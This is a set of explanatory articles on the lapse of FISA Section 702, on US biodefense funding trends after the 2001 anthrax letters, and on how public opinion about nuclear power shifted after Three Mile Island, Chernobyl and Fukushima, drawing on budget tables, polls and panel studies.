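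Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they run out, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Public opposition is not an obvious cause of the lapse. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) linked the difficulty of passing an extension to an uproar over the choice of acting intelligence chief. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, blamed Republican leaders for blocking votes on reform.

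A 2011 Pew survey, summarised in *Americans' Opinions on National Security and Civil Liberties* (2013), asked about a national identity card that people would have to carry and show to police on request. Congress never created such a card. Instead, it set federal standards for state driving licences in 2005, which the government began enforcing at airports only in 2025.

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001 to take over airport screening, which airlines had mostly left to private contractors. The agency's legal authority has no expiry date, so it has never faced renewal votes like those on the Patriot Act, but most Americans still think airport security is worth the trouble. Public support and the law diverged mainly on surveillance.

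## What happened to biodefense funding after the anthrax letters?

Federal spending on biodefense (protection against deliberate attacks with germs or toxins) rose at least fivefold within four years of the 2001 anthrax letters. Most of the increase lasted, but the grants that help health departments and hospitals prepare lost a much larger share of their funding.

Starting a week after September 11, someone mailed about half a dozen anthrax letters to journalists and politicians. According to a review of the following decade from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, by the time laboratories confirmed the first case on 4 October, nine people had already caught the disease and doctors had mistaken it for something else. At least 22 people became infected, and five died. Spores leaked from the envelopes into scores of buildings, and at least 30,000 people received antibiotics as a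 precaution.

### A surge that became a plateau

The federal government spent $414 million on civilian biodefense in fiscal 2001. That is close to a true baseline, because the fiscal year ended on September 30, four days before the first confirmed anthrax case. In fiscal 2005 the figure was about $7.6 billion, 18 times as much. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives a figure of $6.69 billion in the president's budget for fiscal 2014. These three figures suggest a surge followed by a decline, which is a common account of what happened.

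But the 2005 peak is largely due to accounting. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Companies have little reason to develop such products unless the government promises to buy them, so Congress committed $5.6 billion in advance for ten years of purchases. The money entered the budget in three instalments, including $2.5 billion in fiscal 2005 that agencies could spend until 2008. Excluding BioShield, the 2005 total was about $5.1 billion.

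| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefense, $ billion | Without BioShield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2005 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2012 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2014 (request) | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Biodefense funding fell between 2005 and 2014, but it rose if BioShield is excluded. That rise is also a little misleading, because the 2014 figure is the president's request and includes most of the cost of a large new laboratory for animal diseases. Without the $688 million increase for the Department of Homeland Security, nearly all of it for that laboratory, the request would have been about $5.8 billion, the same as in 2006. Consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2006 and 2013, so a budget that stayed flat in dollars lost around 13% of its purchasing power.

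A separate count, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, includes military programmes and so starts higher, at $1.3 billion in 2001. Excluding BioShield, the total reached $7.0 billion in 2005. Excluding both BioShield and a one-off payment to the postal service, it stayed near $6.5 billion a year from 2004 to 2008. The two counts differ on the size of the surge, but both show that spending settled far above its old level.

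### The grants that shrank

Since 2002, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has paid state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. The grants cover laboratory testing, disease tracking and plans for handing out medicines. Sell and Watson put the 2014 grant request at $658 million, 30% below the 2002 level, which implies the grants started at about $940 million. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows $735 million for both 2025 and 2026. The decline since 2002 is much steeper after adjusting for consumer prices.

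| Fiscal year | State and local preparedness grants, $ million | In 2002 dollars, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | about 940 | 940 |
| 2006 | 823 | 730 |
| 2010 | 761 | 630 |
| 2014 (request) | 658 | 500 |
| 2025 | 735 | 410 |

The grants lost more than half their value in 23 years. The older figures are for a slightly broader budget line, so the true fall may be a little smaller. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for public health funding, asks Congress for $1 billion in fiscal 2027 in its briefing *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). Even that amount would buy about 40% less than the grants did in 2002.

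The grant has still shrunk much more slowly than worry about terrorism, which fell within weeks in late 2001. If the whole grant will eventually fall to zero, its half-life in constant dollars is about 13 years based on 2002 to 2014, and about 19 years based on 2002 to 2025. The longer period gives a longer half-life, which suggests that some of the money is close to permanent.

Grants to hospitals fell faster, from $474 million in 2006 to $240 million in 2026. By 2025 they had lost about two-thirds of their value after inflation. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) calls the grant programme the only federal funding for the healthcare system's readiness. It reports consistent cuts from 2003 to 2018, though Sell and Watson's figures show a brief recovery in 2010.

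### More money for vaccines and drugs

While the grants shrank, spending on medical products grew. Three programmes account for most of it. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through late-stage development. BioShield buys the finished products, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. All three are now part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, whose operating plan, ASPR (2026), gives the final figures for fiscal 2026.

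| $ million | 2014 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARDA | 415 | 1,050 | 760 | 1,060 |
| BioShield | 250 | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Stockpile | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| State and local grants | 658 | 735 | 350 | 750 |
| Hospital grants | 255 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Between the 2014 request and the 2026 budget, the three product lines together grew to almost two and a half times their earlier size. The two grant lines together grew by 7%, far less than inflation. No 2026 total uses Sell and Watson's definition, so these lines are the best available guide to how funding has changed since 2014.

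The president's 2027 request would widen the gap, cutting the product lines by about 14% and the grants by 64%. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) lists BARDA at $654 million, but that excludes salaries the request moves elsewhere in the budget. Under the old accounting, BARDA would get $760 million and the stockpile would stay at $1 billion. The request also adds $325 million for a reserve of drug ingredients, more than the $290 million it cuts from BARDA.

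Congress has been reluctant to go that far. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved small increases for the state and local grants and for all three product lines. But it agreed to end the main hospital grants, citing a shortage of funds, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) by NACCHO, which represents local health departments. The Senate had not yet published its own bill.

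### Why most of the money stayed

Most of the spending went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as research on infectious disease or preparing hospitals for any sudden rush of patients. Sell and Watson counted a programme in full if at least one major part of it was specifically for biodefense. By their estimate, multi-purpose programmes made up 88% ($5.86 billion) of the 2014 total, and only 12% ($835 million) was for biodefense alone. The $6.69 billion total therefore greatly overstates what the country was spending specifically on defending against bioterrorism.

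Having several purposes probably helped programmes survive, because supporters could point to the most recent emergency. Congress renewed BioShield in 2013 through a law named for pandemics and "all hazards". The law authorised $2.8 billion over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). Trust for America's Health now defends the state and local grants mainly by citing hurricanes, wildfires, measles and the 2026 World Cup. One of its examples is Washington State, which used planning paid for by the grants to deliver air cleaners during the 2023 wildfire season.

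The budget figures offer some support for this explanation. Between 2006 and 2013, funding for programmes with several purposes rose by 3% before adjusting for inflation, while funding for programmes devoted solely to biodefense fell by 23%. A broad mission seems to help a programme keep its funding but doesn't guarantee it, since the hospital grants also served several purposes and lost more than most.

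The surge also created organisations and buildings that need money every year. Congress established the Department of Homeland Security, and the health department gained a preparedness office and BARDA. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted about $1.9 billion spent or requested by 2008 to build or improve at least 20 high-containment laboratories. Closing a laboratory wastes the cost of building it, and an agency with a permanent staff requests a new budget each year whether or not the public is worried.

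Drug companies also gained a financial interest in the programme. BioShield's purchases included 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for $505 million and 18.75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine for $448 million. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the programme had added 11 products to the stockpile and that about 80 more were in development. Many of these products have no large customer besides the federal government, so their makers depend on further federal orders, and the government risks losing its suppliers if it stops buying.

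Both parties supported biodefense funding. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years of joint support from the White House and Congress under Presidents Bush and Obama. Public alarm is a less likely explanation for the later years, since hardly any Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem by 2010. At a U.S. House hearing in February 2014, a subcommittee leader feared that people had "lost sight" of what a biological attack could do. BioShield funding still more than tripled between the 2014 request and 2026.

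### Why local preparedness lost out

Limits on federal spending explain part of the decline in state and local grants. Automatic cuts took effect in 2013, and CDC's main budget was lower that year than in any other from 2011 to 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). But the grants had already fallen by about a fifth between 2002 and 2008, and they fell another 13% in 2011, so the 2013 cuts cannot explain most of the decline.

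Nobody was in charge of the whole biodefense budget, either. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) explains that each agency negotiates its own request with the White House budget office. In 2017 GAO, Congress's auditor, found no mechanism for setting biodefense priorities across agencies. Congress can therefore expand the stockpile and cut grants for the people who would distribute its contents without weighing the two against each other.

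About $2 billion of the original BioShield fund also went to other programmes and emergencies, according to Sell and Watson. Most of that went to BARDA, which worked on similar threats, but $304 million went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and $137 million to pandemic influenza. The annual totals "without BioShield" therefore still include some BioShield money that agencies spent through other programmes.

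The largest sums for health departments have come through emergency supplements, which Congress passes after an outbreak has begun.

| Outbreak | Supplementary money for CDC |
| --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $2.0 billion, of which $1.4 billion went to state and local partners |
| Ebola, 2014–2015 | $1.8 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $394 million |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | $25.2 billion directly, and more than $40 billion in grants from another health department account |

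By September 2024, state, tribal and local agencies had received $59.6 billion in COVID-19 grants. The regular preparedness grants would take 81 years to provide that much at their 2026 level. A health department can use a short-term supplement to buy tests and protective equipment, but it can't easily use one to hire an epidemiologist for a twenty-year career. Trust for America's Health argues that short-term money cannot sustain a trained workforce. The group has an obvious interest in larger grants, but the Congressional Research Service also finds that supplements have sometimes coincided with cycles of growth and decline in public health capacity.

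Congress tried to break this cycle by putting about $3.5 billion of the COVID-19 money towards a five-year programme to hire staff and modernise data systems in 107 health departments. That programme ends in November 2027, and funding for the staff it hired may end then too. The government has also taken some funds back, and by May 2026 it had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent.

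CDC's regular budget for its main programmes grew by 9% in 2022 and 11% in 2023. It has been almost flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. Consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so inflation has cancelled nearly all of the increase.

In the budget for 2019, Congress addressed the delay before emergency money arrives by creating a reserve that CDC can draw on as soon as an infectious disease emergency begins or seems imminent. The reserve held $541 million in March 2026. An older public health emergency fund, which Congress has neglected for years, had $56,508.

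### Did the spending buy safety?

In 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health, Elias Zerhouni, objecting that biodefense was diverting research from diseases that mattered more to public health. They compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded since 2001. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and those for harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell from 490 to 289.

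Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the allergy and infectious diseases institute, denied diverting any money. The letter's figures show a large change in what scientists were studying, but not where the new money came from. The total across the three groups rose by 8%, and some researchers may simply have moved into a growing field. In the Combating Terrorism Center's review, the political scientist Leonard Cole concludes that biodefense money benefited other research as well, though the accounts were too tangled to settle the dispute.

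In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, as the sender of the letters. He died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the US government greatly expanded its biodefense programme in response to an attack by someone who worked in it.

Cole gives an estimate that the number of people working with dangerous agents rose from about 700 just before the attacks to more than 14,000 by 2008. The number of planned or operating laboratories at the highest level of containment had tripled to 15. In Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, the microbiologist Richard Ebright argues that every person with access is a potential source of another attack. More laboratories also increase the chance of an accident. Cole accepts both risks but considers it overwrought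 to say that the expansion made the country less safe overall, and points out that Ivins was a veteran rather than a new recruit. However, that also means long service does not rule out an attack by an insider.

Early efforts to develop biodefense products went poorly. In 2002 Fauci set a goal of producing a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen diseases within ten years. By 2008, none of these products was in commercial production. BioShield's first contract, worth $877 million, went to VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. The company's anthrax vaccine proved unstable, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 before paying out much of the money. BioWatch, a $534 million network that sampled city air for germs, had serious technical and operational problems, according to a scientific committee.

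Results have improved since then. By January 2026 BARDA had supported 109 approvals, licences or clearances from the Food and Drug Administration, and 27 BioShield products had reached the stockpile or were held in reserve by their manufacturers. These figures come from ASPR itself and count products, not lives saved. No large biological attack has tested whether the country could deliver the products in time. Delivery would depend partly on the health departments and hospitals whose grants have shrunk.

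Very little of the money went towards preventing an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that less than 2% of spending from 2001 to 2008 went to prevention, such as securing dangerous germs and finding civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. The centre campaigns for arms control and wanted that share to grow, but the imbalance is large, and stockpiled medicines help only after an attack has happened.

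## How did Three Mile Island and Chernobyl change views of nuclear power?

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, Americans became more critical of nuclear power and stayed that way. In West Germany, France and Britain, support recovered to its earlier level within about a year. Chernobyl, seven years later, had a much larger effect in Europe, and much of that effect remained at the end of the 1980s.

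### Three Mile Island in the United States

*Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in the magazine Resources, reviewed more than 40 polls from the ten months after the accident. In one of the two main series, the pollster Harris asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants.

| Date | Supporters' lead over opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Before the accident | 26 points |
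| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Through August, the accident's effect on support faded with a half-life of about two months. At that rate, supporters' lead would have been nearly back to 26 points by January. But support dipped again after the commission investigating the accident published its report in late October, and by January supporters had regained less than half of the lead they had lost.

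Some of the change attributed to the Three Mile Island accident happened before it. In Gallup polls, opposition to a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, days after the accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the Harris question shortly after the accident, the results were almost the same. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" also changed little. It was 30% the week after the accident, 2 points higher than in October.

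*Resources* suggests that people could interpret the Three Mile Island accident according to what they already believed. Supporters of nuclear power could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems had worked, and opponents could reply that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

Americans remained more wary of nuclear power after Three Mile Island than they had been before it. In Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears Chernobyl*, the share who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident, and was still 55% in 1980. Approval of nuclear power then fell from about 50% in 1979–80 to 35% just before Chernobyl, according to figures cited in Mulder's (2012) *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power*. Three Mile Island does not obviously explain a decline that continued for years afterwards. IEEE Spectrum's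 *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, found that much of the change in the early 1980s coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

### Three Mile Island abroad

*Public responses to Chernobyl* (Renn, 1987) describes a short rise in opposition to nuclear power in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia. Within a year, confidence was back to its earlier level or higher. Renn attributes the increase in German confidence to the Iran crisis of 1979, so the recovery was not just a matter of people forgetting the accident. In Spain and Italy, where many people had been undecided, the public became more sceptical and remained so.

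Other polls suggest that in some countries the accident did little to increase opposition to nuclear power. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares surveys taken in five countries before and after the accident. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in West Germany and Japan, and if anything fell in France. Although 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic, opposition there had been falling since 1977, and the accident did not stop the decline.

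### The first reaction to Chernobyl

Support for nuclear power dropped in most countries after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Renn collected these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Soon after Chernobyl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany: in favour of the national nuclear programme | 52% (1982) | 29% |
| Britain: in favour of more nuclear generation | 34% (March 1986) | 18% (May 1986) |
| Britain: against new stations, or for closing existing ones | 53% (March 1986) | 75% (May 1986) |
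| United States: against a local plant | 45% (1976), 60% (1979) | 70% (May 1986) |

The British figures are the best evidence of the accident's effect, because the two surveys were only two months apart. The German baseline was four years old, and the American increase since 1979 covers seven years in which opinion was changing anyway. American opposition to nuclear power in general rose by only about 5 points, to 49%.

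Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared opposition to nuclear power in 11 countries before Chernobyl, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose in all of them, by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia but only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. Countries with higher average radiation doses tended to have larger increases (correlation 0.82). Hohenemser and Renn conclude that the public's reaction was surprisingly rational, given how confusing the official advice was. Greece was an exception, since its average dose was about a quarter of Austria's but its increase in opposition was among the largest. Governments in heavily affected countries also took more protective action, which may itself have alarmed people.

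### How much of the change lasted

Within a year, West German support for nuclear power regained nearly 10 of the 23 points it had lost. Hohenemser and Renn found that almost half of the increase in opposition across the 11 countries they studied remained after a year. If all of the increase was temporary, its half-life was about one year.

Later surveys show concern fading more slowly than that. *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community* (Hofrichter and Reif, 1990) used the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of the Community's member states. Across the Community, the share of respondents who considered the risks of nuclear power unacceptable was 38% before Chernobyl, 55% in autumn 1986, 50% in 1987 and 51% in summer 1989. The share was therefore still 13 points above its pre-Chernobyl level in summer 1989, whereas a half-life of one year would have left only 2 to 3 of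 the 17 extra points recorded in autumn 1986.

Both sets of figures fit a plateau better. The first Eurobarometer after the accident took place about five months later, when some of the initial alarm had probably faded. Most of the alarm that remained then lasted. But Europeans were also becoming more concerned about the environment in general during these years. Hofrichter and Reif connect this trend to the renewed loss of support for nuclear power in Britain and Belgium between 1987 and 1989, so the plateau may not be entirely due to Chernobyl.

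### The Dutch panel

Most of these polls questioned new people each time. In a Dutch study, the same group of citizens answered questions about nuclear power two months before the Chernobyl accident and one, six and 19 months after it (Verplanken, 1989, *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*).

| Time of survey | Attitude to nuclear power | Judged chance of a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant |
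| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months before | Baseline | Baseline |
| 1 month after | More negative | Far higher |
| 6 months after | Less negative than at 1 month | Higher still |
| 19 months after | The most negative of all four surveys | The highest of all four surveys |

Over the study's first six months, these attitudes followed the ordinary pattern of fading concern, but they later rose above their first peak. A decay curve can't describe that rise, because it can only fall, whether quickly, slowly or to a plateau.

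The participants' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe rose in a roughly straight line from the accident to the end of 1987, even as their attitudes to nuclear power softened and then hardened. These estimates also became more closely related to attitudes over time. The participants' views of the benefits of nuclear power did not change immediately after the accident, but they gradually came to think the benefits less likely. Perhaps the first shock wore off while people were still working out what the accident meant for reactors at home. That would fit Slovic's idea that an accident matters as a signal of future trouble, but the study does not show what caused the later hardening.

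The panel had no comparison group, and answering the earlier surveys may have affected people's later answers. Its baseline also came at an unusual time. Mulder, who collected 30 Dutch polls, found that opposition to new plants had been falling since 1981 and was no longer an absolute majority by 1986. Attitudes at the end of 1987 were the most antinuclear the panel recorded, but the Dutch public may have been more antinuclear before the panel began.

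National polls support the panel's main finding that the change lasted. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) report in *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* that about 60% of the Dutch had a negative attitude to large-scale nuclear power from 1986 to 1993, and almost 90% opposed new plants. Mulder describes opposition to expansion as solid for almost two decades.

Verplanken also found only a weak relationship between how much people said their attitudes had changed and the actual change. Pollsters often ask people whether an event changed their minds. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Verplanken's Dutch result suggests that such answers are a poor substitute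 for a survey taken before the event.

### Two small American studies

Two studies in the United States, both too small to show much about the country as a whole, found far less change. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared answers to a questionnaire about risks from before and after the accident. The first group was 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh, in early April 1986. The second, in late May, was 19 other students on the same programme and 36 other adults in the city. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' average rating of dread rose from 5.4 to 5.8, while their rating of severity, meaning how certain a mishap was to be fatal, fell from 5.5 to 4.8. Overall perceived risk rose from 4.0 to 4.4 among the students, but it was 3.9 in the full May sample. With so few students, only a change of about 1.3 points in overall perceived risk would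 have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

*Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions of nuclear plant accident risks* is stronger in one respect, because it surveyed the same 69 people five months before the accident and one month after it. They lived near a nuclear plant in south-western Washington State. After Chernobyl, they thought and talked about the plant more often, but their expectations of cancer and genetic damage from an accident there fell.

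Both studies found that people expected somewhat less harm from a nuclear accident than they had before. McDaniels points out that Chernobyl had caused relatively few documented deaths by late May. People who had imagined a reactor accident killing thousands at once may have found the early news reassuring, even while it increased their dread.

These results don't contradict the Dutch panel. The United States received almost no fallout, and both studies ended about a month after the accident, so neither could have detected a slow rise in perceived risk like the one in the Netherlands.

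### Why did some countries change more than others?

Renn's explanation is an "inoculation effect". People who have already formed an opinion about nuclear power and committed themselves to it are partly immune to bad news, while undecided people may take an accident as a reason to choose a side. Hohenemser and Renn set out what this means for each group:

- Undecided people become opponents and stay opposed.
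- Some supporters waver or turn against nuclear power, but they may return if the accident does not seem to affect them.
- Opponents become more certain.

In a made-up example, an accident turns 60% of undecided people and 20% of supporters into opponents. All the former supporters later change back, but the formerly undecided people stay opposed. In a country with 40% in favour, 30% against and 30% undecided, opposition jumps from 30% to 56% and settles at 48%. In a country with 55% in favour, 40% against and 5% undecided, it jumps from 40% to 54% and settles at 43%. The lasting increase is 18 points in the first country and 3 in the second, because the first had more undecided people.

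There is some evidence that people interpreted Chernobyl in line with their existing views of nuclear power. *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion* (Poortinga, 2014) summarises research by Eiser and colleagues, who found that supporters tended to see the accident as an isolated event or blame conditions specific to Chernobyl. Opponents saw it as proof that the technology was unsafe and became even more negative.

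In 1987, Renn predicted where the change in opinion after Chernobyl would last. He expected it to last where fallout had been heavy or many people had been undecided, as in much of central, eastern and southern Europe, and to be temporary in Britain, France, Spain, Ireland and the United States. Hofrichter and Reif's later survey figures cover four of these countries well enough to check his predictions.

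| Country | Renn's prediction | Support before Chernobyl | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Temporary change | 41% | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| France | Temporary change | Ahead of opposition | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| Italy | Lasting change | 42% | 16% | About 20% | About 20% |
| West Germany | Lasting change | Ahead of opposition | About 30% | About 30% | 30% |

Renn was right about Italy and West Germany, and at first about Britain and France. But by 1989 opponents outnumbered supporters in both Britain and France. Ireland is not a useful test because support there had already fallen from 45% in 1978 to 13% in 1982, probably due to domestic politics and anger at Britain's Sellafield nuclear site.

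Other events make it hard to judge Chernobyl's long-term effect on British opinion. Poortinga told PoliticsHome, in *Where was the Fukushima effect*, that Chernobyl had led to long-term opposition in the 1980s. Pidgeon (2011) reports that British opposition in 2010 was well below European levels after the accident. In between, according to an article from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, a scandal over falsified fuel records at Sellafield damaged the industry's reputation, and later worries about energy prices and climate change improved it.

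Experts disagree about how much Chernobyl changed American opinion. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) writes that the accident "crystallized opposition", which was still at 60% in 1999. Yet IEEE Spectrum reports Rosa's view that it had little effect. Bisconti Research, a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, reports in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that favourable views dipped slightly and were higher by the autumn. Much of the American opposition had developed before 1986, so its persistence afterwards is weak evidence of a lasting Chernobyl effect. Opposition has since declined, and 59% of Americans now favour more nuclear plants, according to Pew Research Center.

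Renn's account predicts lasting change from both heavy fallout and a large undecided public, so a country can fit it for either reason, and these comparisons can't separate the two. Fewer than 5% of people in Finland and West Germany were undecided before the accident, which should have limited their reaction, but both countries had substantial fallout and large increases in opposition. The radiation dose may explain much of the pattern without any inoculation.

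Dutch opinion before Chernobyl also suggests that newly committed opponents may not stay committed. The undecided share fell from around 50% in 1975 to about 10% in 1980, and Mulder concludes that most of the people who had made up their minds opposed new plants. After 1981, though, opposition fell for five years and the undecided share grew again. Mulder suggests that a national debate on energy, which the government organised with some 3,000 local meetings, restored some trust. If so, people can give up a position they took only a few years earlier without forgetting why they took it.

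### Opposing reactors without changing one's diet

Many people who turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl did little to protect themselves from the fallout. Renn describes a survey of 1,965 West Germans in which only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health. Another 46% denied this, and 39% were unsure. More than 70% wanted to ban nuclear power or at least freeze its development, including many who saw no danger to themselves.

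After Chernobyl, the government and most interest groups recommended changes in diet across almost all of West Germany, but many people ignored the advice. Early analysis suggested that those who most needed protection took no more precautions than anyone else. Newspapers reported people digging up contaminated topsoil, burning clothes and staying indoors for almost two weeks, but Renn stresses that such reactions were not typical.

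Renn thinks that contradictory advice left people confused and angry, and that they directed part of this anger at nuclear power. Official limits on radiation in milk differed so much that milk on sale in Bavaria would have been illegal in neighbouring Hesse. Part of the gap may also exist simply because it is easier to tell an interviewer that the country should close its reactors than to go without fresh vegetables and milk every day.

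## How did Fukushima change views of nuclear power, and for how long?

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, support for nuclear power fell in nearly every country where pollsters asked about it. The drop was modest in most places, and one German measure of concern was back to normal within a year. In Japan, support for restarting reactors stayed low for most of a decade and then rose sharply within about two years.

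Researchers could measure Fukushima's effect on views of nuclear power better than they could measure Chernobyl's. Some had questioned people shortly before the accident and could go back to them, and two large surveys were under way when it happened.

### The Swiss panels

Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed German-speaking Swiss by post in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. The 463 people who answered all three surveys became moderately less accepting of nuclear power on average, but their answers were highly correlated over time, so those who had been more favourable than other respondents before the accident mostly still were afterwards.

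For a second Swiss panel study, *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 people by telephone about 15 months before the accident and again about 20 months after it. Perceived risk rose somewhat, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents. They seemed to have switched mainly because they now saw fewer benefits in nuclear power.

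Swiss politicians had meanwhile decided to phase out nuclear power. Perhaps supporters who heard that the country could manage without its reactors saw less reason to accept a risk they had always known about. Or people may have turned against nuclear power for other reasons and then played down its benefits. Two surveys can't show which change came first. But if perceived benefits matter this much, support could recover when electricity becomes expensive, even among people who fear an accident as much as before.

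Swiss opinion of nuclear energy recovered very little over the next three years. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, asked a new sample of people in each survey to rate their view of nuclear energy from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against). The average was 2.9 in March 2012, 2.9 in March 2013 and 2.8 in May and June 2014. Even that small shift may be due to timing, because the first two surveys took place around the accident's anniversary and the third did not.

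These surveys have no baseline, but two other figures give some idea of how far opinion moved. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Berne backed a new nuclear plant. In a yearly Swiss survey that Kristiansen and colleagues cite, worry about radioactive contamination stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 out of 10 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 to 5.7 in 2011.

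### Near a Chinese nuclear plant

The reaction was much stronger in Lianyungang, a Chinese city near the Tianwan nuclear plant. Huang, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 300 residents in August 2008 and 368 others within four weeks of the accident (*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, 2013).

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | August 2008 | March–April 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
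| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefits | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Trust in the government | 3.15 | 2.81 |
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |

Perceived risk rose by nearly two standard deviations, a very large effect, while acceptance fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The share who opposed building a nuclear plant in their own city rose by 41 percentage points. On three more general questions, such as whether China should use nuclear power at all, support fell by 23 to 36 points but opposition rose by only 6 to 11. Most of the lost supporters had apparently become neutral. Acceptance fell furthest among people living within 20 kilometres of the plant.

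The two surveys sampled different people more than two and a half years apart, so the accident may not have caused the whole change. Still, it is hard to think of another event that would have pushed perceived risk so close to the top of the scale.

*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) found that all four measures had partly recovered three years after the accident. Acceptance recovered most in the groups where it had fallen most. But residents had become much less tolerant of serious incidents. In 2011, half of them would accept one no more than once in 150 years, and by the third survey they wanted such incidents to be rarer still. Evidently, people can come to accept a technology again while demanding that it be safer.

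### Surveys that the accident interrupted

Vogl's *Fukushima Effect on Environmental Attitudes* compared answers to the same survey questions before and after the accident in 32 countries, using International Social Survey Programme interviews from 2010 and 2011. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of the danger nuclear plants pose to the environment rose from 67 to 76. General environmental concern hardly changed (49 before, 48 after). Vogl adjusted for lasting differences between countries, which matters because they did not all run the survey at the same time. The perceived danger did not decline over the remaining months of interviews.

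The German evidence is stronger because it tracks individuals. A national household panel interviewed about 10,000 people in both 2010 and 2011, and roughly half of the 2011 interviews took place before the accident. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) could therefore compare how much each person's answers had changed since the previous year between those interviewed before the accident and those interviewed after it.

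After the Fukushima accident, the share of Germans who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, from 28%. Concern about crime, health, jobs and the economy did not change significantly, and neither did life satisfaction. Goebel and colleagues also found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the accident had happened on the same date in 2010 or 2012.

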